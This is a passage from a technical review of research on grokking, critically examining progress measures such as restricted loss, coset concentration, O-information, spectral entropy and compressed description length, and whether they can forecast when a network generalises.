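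Their proposed algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and choosing a representation means choosing a frequency. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices of a and b, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c, and uses the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, as the score of c. For the representation their networks relied on most, the trace is the number of objects left in their original place, minus one, so the right answer scores highest because it alone leaves all five in place.

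Chughtai and colleagues then redefined restricted and excluded loss using representations in place of frequencies. The same three phases appeared, with some overlap, and test accuracy again rose during cleanup, after restricted loss had started to fall. The method therefore works on a second family of tasks. It still depends on hindsight, however, because the networks differed across 50 seeds in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order.

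Chughtai and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the initial weights to predict which features a network will learn, and Varma and colleagues remark that the key frequencies in modular addition are typically the ones that are strongest at the start of training. If that pattern is reliable, researchers could use those frequencies to compute restricted loss from the first step. Neither paper tests such a forecast.

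Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on the same task but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. Nearly every neuron sorted rearrangements into classes called cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5 form one coset. A neuron for this coset adds one value for a and one for b, and the two cancel when the combination sends object 1 to place 5. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any rearrangement.

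The two accounts are hard to distinguish from the outputs alone. When the combination of a and b is followed by the inverse of c, the number of objects that stay in place equals the number that the combination and c send to the same place. A network that counts shared cosets would therefore produce the scores that the matrix account predicts. Stander and colleagues show that this explains why the logits fit the representations so well.

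Their account has its own progress measure, coset concentration. For a subgroup H, this is the sum of a neuron's variances within the cosets of H, divided by its total variance. It approaches zero when the neuron gives the same value throughout each coset. The group of permutations of five objects has only 156 subgroups, so one can compute the measure for all of them at any training step and keep the lowest value, without needing the finished network. In one neuron the value fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to less than 0.00001 at step 130,000. But in the run they plot, the median over neurons dropped only as the validation loss was approaching a small value, so the measure detects generalisation but gives little warning of it.

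Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. To compare explanations, they turned each one into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network faster than checking every input would. Across 100 networks, the program based on the coset account never proved a minimum accuracy above zero. The program based on their own account, which combines the two, proved at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks. For many of the rest, they could identify where the network departs from their description.

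A proven lower bound of zero on accuracy does not show that an explanation is false, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because translating the explanation into a program may have made the bound too low. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by intervening on the network, for instance by swapping its two embeddings, and observing the predicted effects. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot hold and got results in the same direction. This is more worrying than the zero bound, because it means that passing such tests is weaker support than it seems. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic work in general.

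A progress measure can still work when the description of the circuit behind it is incomplete. Restricted loss for permutations keeps the part of the logits that matches the traces, and counting shared cosets also produces that part. The curve can therefore track generalisation whether the network multiplies matrices or counts cosets. The causal claim is less secure, because a researcher who explains the curve by the growth of a matrix multiplier may be describing something the network does not contain.

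### Different algorithms for modular addition

A measure is in more trouble when networks solve the task in a way that changes the outputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm besides the one Nanda and colleagues describe, which they call the Clock. The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint gives the answer. The score is

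|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is small when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6, while the Pizza gives it a score of 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6.

Zhong and colleagues studied a network with constant attention, which cannot easily multiply its inputs. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent. Ordinary attention produced the Clock, settings between constant and ordinary attention produced either, and some networks may combine the two. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was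 about 12 per cent or less with two to four layers. The cut-off for a circle was strict, so some of the others may still use periodic features. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found a variant of the Clock in every network that generalised under weight decay, but in one of them the cosine formula explained only 64 per cent of the variance.

The formulas show how this would distort the measures. Restricted loss keeps only waves in a + b. In a Pizza network, it would replace the factor that depends on a − b with its average, about 0.64, and so measure the loss of a simpler algorithm than the one the network runs. Excluded loss would remove only that average, and the rest of the factor still favours the right answer for many pairs of nearby numbers. Excluded loss would therefore rise less than in a Clock network and understate how far the circuit had formed.

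For networks without circles, the measures might not change at all, so a flat curve could mean either that the run is making no progress or that it is building a different circuit. Zhong and colleagues offer two statistics for distinguishing the Clock from the Pizza, but applied them to networks that had already reached perfect validation accuracy.

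## Evidence from neuron statistics: synergy and redundancy

A measure that does not refer to a particular circuit would avoid this problem. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Kenzo Clauw, Sebastiano Stramaglia and Daniele Marinazzo, 2024) derives one from how neurons' activations depend on each other. It hypothesises that a network generalises when a group of neurons begins to act together, and that their joint statistics should change before test accuracy rises.

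### Entropy and mutual information

If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy, or uncertainty, in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, use the die as an example. Learning that a roll is even leaves three equally likely values, so the entropy falls from log₂ 6 to log₂ 3, which is exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, whereas ordinary correlation can be zero for variables that are closely related.

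Each neuron's activation is a random variable because the network's input is a randomly chosen pair of numbers.

Three or more variables can depend on one another in different ways. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare an encrypted letter and its key, which are synergistic because they reveal the message only together, with two copies of the plain letter, which are redundant because each reveals the whole message. Researchers have proposed at least 19 ways of calculating separate amounts of synergy and redundancy, without reaching a consensus. Clauw and colleagues avoided choosing among them by using a quantity that gives only the balance between synergy and redundancy.

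### O-information

That quantity is the O-information, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, define for n variables as

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all the variables except Xⱼ)].

The O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. It is always zero for two variables. For three, it equals the sum of the three single entropies, minus the joint entropies of the three pairs, plus the joint entropy of all three variables.

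The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three bits (the two inputs and the result) are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

| Variables | All three together | Sum of singles | Sum of pairs | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one fair bit | 1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| Two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or | 2 | 3 | 6 | −1 |

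A third case uses continuous variables. Let X, Y and a noise term be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let Z be their sum. X and Y each give 0.29 bits of information about Z. Together they give 0.79 bits, which is 0.21 more than the sum of the separate amounts, so Ω is −0.21 bits.

Because Ω measures the balance between synergy and redundancy, a value near zero is ambiguous. Rosas and colleagues point out that the two may cancel, or the variables may depend on each other only in separate pairs.

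### From 250 neurons to two curves

Clauw and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40 per cent of the addition table and five seeds for each experiment. There are too many subsets of 250 neurons to check, so they first sorted the neurons into 10 groups with similar activations. They then computed the O-information of all 1,013 subsets of two to ten groups. They use the lowest value as their measure of synergy and the highest as their measure of redundancy.

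The two curves therefore usually describe different sets of neurons, and either set can change during training. A rise in synergy might mean that the same neurons have become more interdependent or that the search has selected a different subset. The possible range of Ω also grows with the number of variables (for n bits, it runs from −(n − 2) to n − 2), which tends to favour large subsets.

Some synergy is also likely in a network that has learned nothing. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) reports that synergy is prevalent in large systems in general, extending an earlier finding about sets of three normally distributed variables. A network's level of synergy is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the synergy in untrained networks of the same size.

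### The phases

With low weight decay, Clauw and colleagues distinguish five phases.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Performance on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | – |
| Emergence | rises | falls | loss peaks |
| Divergence | falls | falls | loss has a small peak |
| Delayed emergence | rises | rises | – |
| Decoupling | falls | rises | accuracy rises |

They interpret this as the network first learning simple features separately, then starting to combine them, though with little weight decay the combination does not yet generalise. Later the network finds a combination that does, and finally it drops the interactions that have become unnecessary.

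With a weight decay of 2, emergence led directly to decoupling and the delay before generalisation was shorter. In a run without weight decay, with the initial weights multiplied by 8 and the weight norm held constant, redundancy dropped quickly and synergy rose later.

The curves show when the statistics changed, but the account of failed and successful combinations is an interpretation, because O-information does not identify which features the neurons represent or whether a subset computes anything useful. The number of phases also depends on the setting, so an observer partway through a run could not easily tell emergence from delayed emergence.

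The paper is inconsistent about some of its settings. It gives the low weight decay as 0.01 in the description of the experiment and as 0.1 in the captions and most of the later text.

### Whether an early peak predicts grokking

The claim most relevant to forecasting is that a small early peak in synergy predicts whether a network will grok. The evidence for this claim comes from seven settings.

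| Setting | Grokked? | Synergy early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | yes | peak |
| Weight decay 2 | yes | peak |
| Weight decay 10 | no | lower |
| Weight decay 50 | no | lower |
| Initial weights × 8 | yes | peak |
| Initial weights × 1 | no | drops and does not recover |
| Initial weights × 50 | no | drops and does not recover |

For the last row, the text lists a factor of 5 as too high, but the captions list 50. Since a factor of 8 worked, 50 is almost certainly the intended value.

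This study improves on many others of grokking by including failures, but these failures are easy to predict. The experiments use AdamW, which in its usual implementation shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At the learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 2 removes 6 per cent per step, a weight decay of 10 removes 30 per cent, and a weight decay of 50 multiplies every weight by −0.5. Networks trained this way may struggle to learn even their training examples, and anyone who knew the weight decay could have predicted trouble without measuring synergy. It is harder to predict whether a network will generalise when it has memorised the training set under reasonable settings.

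Clauw and colleagues did not define a threshold for what counts as a peak, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate. They also did not relate the time or height of the peak to the grokking time, so their work gives no way to forecast when a run will generalise. They acknowledge that the idea needs more models and statistical tests.

Synergy rises during the emergence phase, when the test loss also peaks, so it is unclear whether synergy gives any warning beyond what the test loss already provides. The early synergy peak could also be a side effect of memorisation, which comes before grokking anyway.

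Clauw and colleagues also scaled synergy and redundancy to lie between 0 and 1 in their plots, which can't be done for a complete run until it ends, because it requires the run's highest and lowest values. Suppose synergy starts at its minimum of 0, peaks at 0.5 bits at step 1,000 and then falls. The scaled height of that peak is 0.1 if synergy later climbs to 5 bits, but 1 if it never exceeds 0.5 bits again. An alarm would therefore have to use the unscaled values, with a threshold fixed on other runs. It could go off only after synergy had started to fall, because a peak can't be recognised before then.

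### An estimate made from pairwise correlations

Estimating the entropy of ten continuous variables directly would take a lot of data, so Clauw and colleagues used the Gaussian-copula method of Ince and colleagues. This method replaces each activation with its rank among all the examples and converts the ranks to values from a normal distribution. It then treats the variables as jointly normal, which gives a simple formula for their entropy.

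The ranking step is harmless, since mutual information and O-information do not change when a variable is stretched without altering its order. The assumption of joint normality is what matters. *Higher-order interactions in neuronal function* gives the resulting formula for O-information, which needs only the variances and pairwise covariances. For three variables with correlations r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃, it becomes

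Ω = ½ log₂ [D / ((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))],

where D = 1 + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃ − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃².

In the example with X, Y and their noisy sum, the correlations are 0, 0.577 and 0.577, so the estimate is ½ log₂ 0.75, or −0.21 bits, which is correct. For the exclusive-or, all three correlations are zero, so the estimate is ½ log₂ 1 = 0, although the true value is −1 bit.

The same error occurs with continuous variables. One example is three normally distributed variables whose signs are random except that their product is always positive. Every pair is independent and the true O-information is again −1 bit, but the estimate is zero apart from sampling error.

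Modular addition has this structure. Rosas and colleagues prove that two independent, uniformly distributed numbers and their sum modulo m have the lowest O-information possible for three variables with m values each. For m = 97 that is −6.6 bits, but the Gaussian-copula estimate would be about zero. The hidden neurons are different variables, and many will be correlated in pairs, so their estimated synergy need not be zero, but the method can still miss the kind of dependence that defines the task.

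Ince and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn users that they are "measuring only Gaussian copula dependence". In their example, y = |x| plus noise, the method gives an estimate of 0 bits of mutual information however closely y follows |x|. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound on mutual information. For O-information, the error can go either way because O-information adds some information terms and subtracts others. For example, if three variables have an exclusive-or relationship and each pair also has a slight positive correlation, the estimate is slightly positive while the true value is close to −1 bit.

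Clauw and colleagues say they study collective interactions that pairwise metrics cannot quantify, but they calculate every O-information estimate for their ten groups from the same 45 pairwise correlations. The estimates can still be informative. The noisy-sum example shows that a set of correlations can imply synergy that is not apparent from any one of them, and Rosas and colleagues note that overlapping pairwise dependencies can produce either sign of Ω. The curves may therefore reflect a real change in the overall pattern of correlations among the neurons, but they are not evidence of interactions that exist only among three or more neurons.

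Brain-imaging researchers face the same difficulty. *Higher‐order functional connectivity analysis of resting‐state functional magnetic resonance imaging data* reports that pairwise covariances can produce apparent four-way connections between brain regions. It proposes measuring cumulants instead, which remove whatever lower-order relationships explain. By this standard, the joint normal model behind the estimates contains no higher-order interaction, because its cumulants above the second order are all zero.

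There is probably enough data here. Ince and colleagues found that a few hundred samples are enough for 5 to 10 dimensions, and the full table modulo 97 has 9,409 pairs. The normal approximation is also common. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that estimating these quantities from data is considerably harder than defining them and typically relies on Gaussian assumptions.

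A direct check would take little compute, at least for three groups at a time. Splitting each group's activation into high and low at its median gives eight combinations per triple, with more than 1,000 examples per combination on average, and ten groups contain only 120 triples. If exclusive-or synergy grows before grokking, counting the examples in each combination should reveal at least the part that survives the split.

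### Retraining the synergistic neurons

To test whether synergistic neurons cause generalisation, Clauw and colleagues picked the subset of neurons with the highest synergy, set all the others to zero and trained the subset alone. They compared its test accuracy with that of the full network and that of the neurons outside the subset.

With a weight decay of 2, the synergistic subset grokked in fewer epochs (passes through the training data) than the full network. With large initial weights, it needed about as many. With low weight decay, the subset taken from the delayed emergence phase performed about as well as the full network, but its accuracy rose less suddenly.

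The comparison with the complement matters most, because a smaller network might grok sooner whichever neurons it contains. Clauw and colleagues concede that this contrast "is not that large" in the settings where emergence led directly to generalisation. The neurons with low synergy could apparently learn the task nearly as well. Clauw and colleagues suspect that their grouping method did not isolate the right neurons, but the result is equally consistent with synergy having little to do with which neurons can generalise. Testing random subsets of the same size would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

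Even a strong contrast would not have established that synergy causes grokking, because the experiment changes which neurons are present, not how synergistic they are. A better test, which Clauw and colleagues suggest for future work, is to switch off synergistic subsets during training and see whether grokking still happens.

They also acknowledge that they used one small architecture on one task, and that their optimiser's own regularising effect may have influenced the results. They wanted to extend the work to transformers, sparse parity and image data, but O-information is difficult to scale to larger networks.

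### Does synergy rise or fall at the transition?

Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), again including Stramaglia, followed up with image data in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*. They trained matrix product states, models from quantum physics that represent a very large table of numbers as a chain of small tables. One task was to tell dresses, sneakers and bags apart in images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels, and the other was to identify vines, olive trees and cropland in satellite data.

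They computed O-information from the model's three class scores instead of from hidden neurons. On the clothing images, grokking coincided with a peak in redundancy. The model trained on satellite images overfitted, and its scores remained synergistic. In the earlier study, by contrast, an early peak in synergy accompanied successful generalisation.

The two results do not strictly conflict. In the decoupling phase of the modular-addition networks, redundancy also rose and synergy fell as test accuracy improved. But *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) suggests testing the opposite hypothesis, that O-information switches from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy. When a change in either direction has a plausible explanation, researchers need to state their prediction before looking at the curves.

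The satellite model is also a weak negative case, because it differs from the clothing model in its data and label reliability as well as in whether it generalised. The redundancy peak did not come before generalisation.

### Mutual information between matrices

Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, use entropy to measure how a network's representations of different training examples relate to each other, rather than how its neurons relate to each other.

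The spectral entropy of a layer is computed from its activation vectors for n examples, each scaled to length 1. Dividing the n-by-n table of dot products between these vectors by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the probabilities in the entropy formula. For example, if two vectors have a dot product of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.72 bits. Two identical vectors would give 0 bits, and two perpendicular vectors would give 1 bit.

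The matrix mutual information of two layers is the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of a third table, made by multiplying the layers' two tables entry by entry. If the dot product is 0.6 in both layers, the third table has 0.36 in its place and an entropy of 0.90 bits, so the mutual information is 0.54 bits.

Tan and Huang measured the mutual information between the first layer and the output after adding random noise to the inputs, because they believe that grokking depends on how robust a network is to small disturbances. They tested this on handwritten digits and on addition modulo 113, with the same transformer design and share of training data as Nanda and colleagues. In both tasks, the mutual information and the entropy of the output alone changed sharply when test accuracy rose quickly. The weight norm had usually started to fall earlier.

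They count this closer timing as an advantage over the weight norm. It helps in detecting the transition but is a drawback for forecasting it. Both quantities need only training inputs, not test labels.

Tan and Huang separately propose a way to predict grokking. They take the absolute difference between each quantity with and without noise, using only the steps before training accuracy reaches 100 per cent. They hypothesise that a network will grok if this difference is very small or falls sharply during that period. If this worked, it would predict grokking before the plateau began.

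The evidence for this rule is thin. The difference was small throughout training on the digits and fell on modular addition, so each of the rule's two conditions comes from a single task. The paper does not define "very small" or test the rule on networks that never generalised, and the rule does not predict when grokking will occur. The paper also proves that the difference must be small if noise barely changes the network's representations. The converse does not follow, and a network could be robust to noise on its training examples and still be wrong about new ones.

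The same paper includes a simple behavioural test of how often the network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a for pairs in the training set. In ordinary training, the network did not learn that the order does not matter until it grokked. This is to be expected, although it surprised Tan and Huang. When 30 per cent of the table is in the training set, the reverse of a training pair is usually a test pair, so the check largely measures test accuracy.

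Adding noise to the inputs during training made the network learn the commutative law soon after fitting the training set, and it also generalised sooner. Penalising the network for treating a + b and b + a differently worked even better. Tan and Huang conclude that learning the law explains the faster generalisation. However, the penalty also adds training data in effect, because it extends each training answer to the reversed pair. This raises the share of the table with a known answer from 30 to about 51 per cent, and networks grok much sooner with more data.

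## Evidence from entropy, rank and compression

Tan and Huang computed spectral entropy from dot products between examples. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) use a closely related entropy that describes the directions in which a layer's activations vary. They propose it as a single number that falls before a network generalises and indicates how much of the plateau remains.

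### Normalised spectral entropy

For a layer of d neurons, one records the activations for a set of inputs, subtracts their average and computes the d-by-d covariance matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along d perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares p₁ to p_d, and the normalised spectral entropy is

H̃ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d.

It is 1 when the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 when they all lie on one line.

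Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with variance 1. If they are uncorrelated, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and H̃ = 1. If their correlation is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and H̃ = 0.47.

The formula is Shannon's, but the shares are fractions of variance rather than probabilities of events. Multiplying the output of one of the two uncorrelated neurons by 3 raises its variance from 1 to 9 and lowers H̃ from 1 to 0.47, yet the activations still contain exactly as much information about the right answer. Truong and colleagues also found that the entropies on training and test examples stayed within 0.02 of each other throughout training, even during the plateau, when accuracy on the two sets differs greatly. The entropy therefore measures the shape of the cloud of activations, not how much information they contain about the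 answer. Computing it requires neither labels nor knowledge of the solution.

### A threshold set at the grokking time

The main experiment trained one-layer transformers on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, with ten seeds and a weight decay of 1. The networks fitted the training set by about step 500 and reached 99 per cent test accuracy at step 14,360 on average. Over that time the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.609, which for a layer of 128 neurons is like going from 44 equally strong directions to 19.

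Truong and colleagues report that the entropy fell below a critical threshold of 0.609 before grokking in every run, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. This cannot be right as stated, because 0.609 is the average entropy at the time of grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since the entropy falls steadily, a run that groks at 0.654 can reach 0.609 only afterwards. The values for five replication runs show how common this is.

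| Seed | Grokking time | Entropy at grokking | Had reached 0.609? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,300 | 0.607 | yes |
| 1 | 11,300 | 0.617 | no |
| 2 | 12,000 | 0.555 | yes |
| 3 | 9,200 | 0.654 | no |
| 4 | 26,500 | 0.621 | no |

The lead of 1,020 steps seems to come from a different rule. In the main results, "collapse" means a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 within five measurements (1,000 steps), and this happened before grokking in all ten runs. But an appendix gives the same 1,020 steps as the gap between crossing 0.609 and grokking.

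The rapid-drop rule can serve as an alarm because it needs only past values. But its average lead is about 7 per cent of the run, and grokking is timed here from when test accuracy reaches 99 per cent, so test accuracy may already be climbing when the alarm goes off. On permutations of five objects, the rule raised an alarm before grokking in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the short training times, which averaged 4,380 steps and left little room for a 1,000-step window.

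The entropy at grokking also depends on the task. It averaged 0.589 for multiplication and 0.655 for permutations. A threshold for a new task therefore has to come from completed runs on that task, and Truong and colleagues recommend using three to five runs.

### Forecasting the remaining time

They also fitted a formula for the number of steps left before grokking:

remaining steps = 245,000 × (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65.

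The formula gives about 5,500 steps before grokking at an entropy of 0.709, about 1,750 at 0.659, and zero at 0.609. It therefore also places grokking at the threshold rather than 1,020 steps after it.

The formula explains about 54 per cent of the variance in remaining time (R² = 0.543). For a single run, the 95 per cent prediction interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, which is wide for runs that take 14,360 steps on average. The gap between the entropy and its threshold was compared with six other predictors using a slightly different fit.

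| Predictor | R² | Size of correlation with remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minus threshold | 0.507 | 0.735 |
| Entropy | 0.379 | 0.733 |
| Weight norm | 0.074 | 0.433 |
| Inverse of weight norm | 0.074 | 0.452 |
| Training error | −0.074 | 0.162 |
| Rate of change of entropy | −0.119 | 0.041 |
| Rate of change of weight norm | −0.164 | 0.112 |

A negative R² means the predictor did worse than always predicting the average. Truong and colleagues say the entropy gap beats every alternative by a factor of at least 6.8, but this is true only of alternatives that do not use the entropy's level. The entropy itself, without subtracting the threshold, correlates with the remaining time almost equally well, as expected, because the two differ by a constant.

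The list omits test loss, which is the most important comparison, and the number of steps already taken. Omitting elapsed steps is probably harmless, because a straight-line fit to them would explain only about 12 per cent of the variance in remaining time for the five replication runs. The entropy therefore appears to carry some information about how far a particular run has progressed.

The accuracy figures are much less impressive than they look. When Truong and colleagues fitted the formula to nine runs and predicted the tenth, the mean error was 3.2 per cent of the grokking time, but only at the last measurement before grokking. Measurements were 200 steps apart, so predicting immediate grokking at that point would be wrong by at most 200 steps, or about 1.4 per cent of an average run.

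The other headline figure is an average warning of 12,370 steps, measured from the first forecast within 20 per cent of the true grokking time to grokking itself. Nobody could have identified that forecast during the run, because checking it requires knowing when the network grokked. An early forecast can also be accurate by luck. At the initial entropy of about 0.78, the formula gives roughly 13,300 steps, which is close to the average grokking time, so a run of typical length gets an accurate forecast before the network has learned anything. The same forecast would be badly wrong for a run like seed 4. A usable warning would need a rule, fixed beforehand, for deciding when to trust the forecast.

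### Mixing the activations

Truong and colleagues tested whether the fall in entropy causes grokking by blending activations during training. Each example's vector became 90 per cent its own and 10 per cent that of the next example in the batch, and the loss averaged the results with and without blending. All ten networks still grokked, but on average about 5,000 steps later than ordinary runs (p = 0.044). When they also rescaled the weights to match the norm of the ordinary runs, 28 of 30 networks grokked, on average about 8,300 steps later than the ordinary runs (p = 0.00005).

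They conclude that entropy collapse, not weight norm, is the main driver of the delay. The delay is real, but the experiment probably does not isolate the effect of entropy. Blending random pairs of examples multiplies all the variances and covariances by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves the shares of variance, and so the entropy, unchanged. Mixing can therefore affect the entropy only by changing what the network learns. Anything that slows learning in general would delay both the fall in entropy and grokking, even if neither caused the other.

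The norm-matched networks also grokked about 3,200 steps later than those with mixing alone. If the norm were irrelevant, matching it should have made little difference. The experiment had no condition that rescaled the weights without mixing, so it did not measure how much delay the rescaling causes by itself.

The claim that mixing keeps the entropy from falling below the threshold is also puzzling, because if it is literally true, ten networks generalised without the collapse that Truong and colleagues regard as necessary. They acknowledge that mixing may alter the gradients and the optimiser's internal estimates, so they call their evidence "interventional" and not fully causal.

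### Fourier alignment and a false alarm

The falling entropy in these networks probably reflects the circular structure that Nanda and colleagues found. In the five replication runs, Truong and colleagues took the ten directions in which the activations varied most. For each direction, they found the wave in a + b that correlated with it most strongly, then averaged the absolute correlations. This average, the Fourier alignment, rose from about 0.12 at the start to about 0.62 at grokking. Before grokking, its correlation with the entropy averaged −0.82, ranging from −0.76 to −0.86 across seeds.

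This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated. Its p-value (below 10⁻¹⁶⁸) was calculated as if successive measurements of one network were independent. The study also includes a more informative case, in which only one of the two quantities changes.

Truong and colleagues trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no attention, on addition modulo 41. Both fitted the training set within 500 steps. In the transformer, the entropy crossed the threshold and the network generalised at about step 1,600. In the MLP, the entropy fell much further, from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps and Fourier alignment never exceeded 0.052. Any threshold near 0.61 would therefore have given a false positive for the MLP, at least within those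 80,000 steps.

So low entropy shows that the activations have concentrated in a few directions, but not that those directions are useful. Truong and colleagues accept that collapse is not sufficient for generalisation. They recommend abandoning runs whose entropy stays more than 0.05 above the threshold for 30,000 steps, and say that this rule identified every failure in their MLP experiments. The rule cannot have identified this failure, because the run's entropy ended far below the threshold.

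They suspect that MLPs lack the right built-in tendencies for the task. But MLPs trained by Chou and colleagues did grok addition modulo 113, as did the fully connected network in which Clauw and colleagues measured O-information, so something about this particular network or its training must also have mattered.

### The size of a compressed network

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) looks for simplicity in a network's weights instead of its activations. If memorising takes more storage than a rule does, as Varma and colleagues also argue, a network that has found the rule should have a shorter description.

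The ideal measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A very short program can print a million 1s, but a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper bound.

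Compressing the raw weights reveals almost nothing, because they contain so much noise from random initialisation and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore first replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its strongest directions. A 128-by-512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but its ten strongest directions can be stored as about 6,400 numbers. They then round the numbers to a grid and compress them with bzip2, a standard program. An automatic search tries many combinations of rank and rounding and keeps the smallest file that changes the training loss by less than a fixed tolerance. The resulting files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

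The experiments measured complexity in transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds. In networks with weight decay or a stronger form of regularisation, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. It stayed high in unregularised networks, none of which generalised. The pattern held for several tolerances.

These curves fit the idea that a rule replaces stored answers, but DeMoss and colleagues did not use them to make a forecast, and they give no threshold or lead time. An observer could again have predicted the failures from the settings. The measure also depends on how good the compression is. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall did not appear for addition and subtraction under ordinary weight decay. A flat curve could therefore mean either that the network has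 not simplified or that the compression method failed to detect the simplification.

In the same study, DeMoss and colleagues also tracked effective rank, which takes less computation to measure. They applied the entropy formula to a weight matrix's singular values, which give the strength of each of its directions, and took the exponential. A matrix with four equally strong directions has an effective rank of 4, and a matrix with only one has an effective rank of 1. Effective rank fell when the regularised networks generalised and stayed near its maximum in the others. When the researchers penalised this entropy during training, the networks grokked and became the most compressible. But they also added noise to these networks' weights and used weight decay, which produced grokking on its own, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of lowering the rank.

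Theory also gives a reason to expect simpler networks to generalise. With high probability, test error exceeds training error by at most about √(K/2n), where K is the complexity and n is the number of training examples. With 20 per cent of the table, n is about 2,550, so this bound falls below 100 per cent only if the network compresses to less than about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes. None of the networks compressed enough for the bound to guarantee anything. The theory supports a link between lower complexity and better generalisation, but it does not give a complexity at which a network should grok.

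### The information bottleneck and neural collapse

A network can also compress the information its activations retain about the input. The information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, holds that a good representation Z keeps the information needed to predict the label Y and discards the rest of the input X. Formally, it minimises I(Z; X) − βI(Z; Y), where β sets the weight given to predicting the label. Some researchers have observed networks fitting their training data first and discarding surplus information later, which resembles the order of events in grokking.

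Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, trace both patterns to neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the representations of each class's training examples contract towards a single point. Their central quantity is the within-class variance v, the average squared distance between a representation and its class mean, with representations scaled to a length of at most 1.

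One of Sakamoto and Sato's theorems states that, for two classes whose means both lie a distance m on the correct side of the boundary, the test error is at most 1/(1 + m²/v). If m = 0.3, reducing v from 0.09 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50 to 10 per cent. Another theorem states that the surplus information, I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y), is at most v/(2σ²). Here σ² is the variance of a little noise that they add to the representation, because the information in a deterministic network can be infinite without it. If σ = 0.1, reducing v from 0.02 to 0.002 lowers the limit from 1 to 0.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With σ = 0.01, both these limits on surplus information would be a hundred times higher, so the amount of surplus information depends partly on the researcher's choice of noise.

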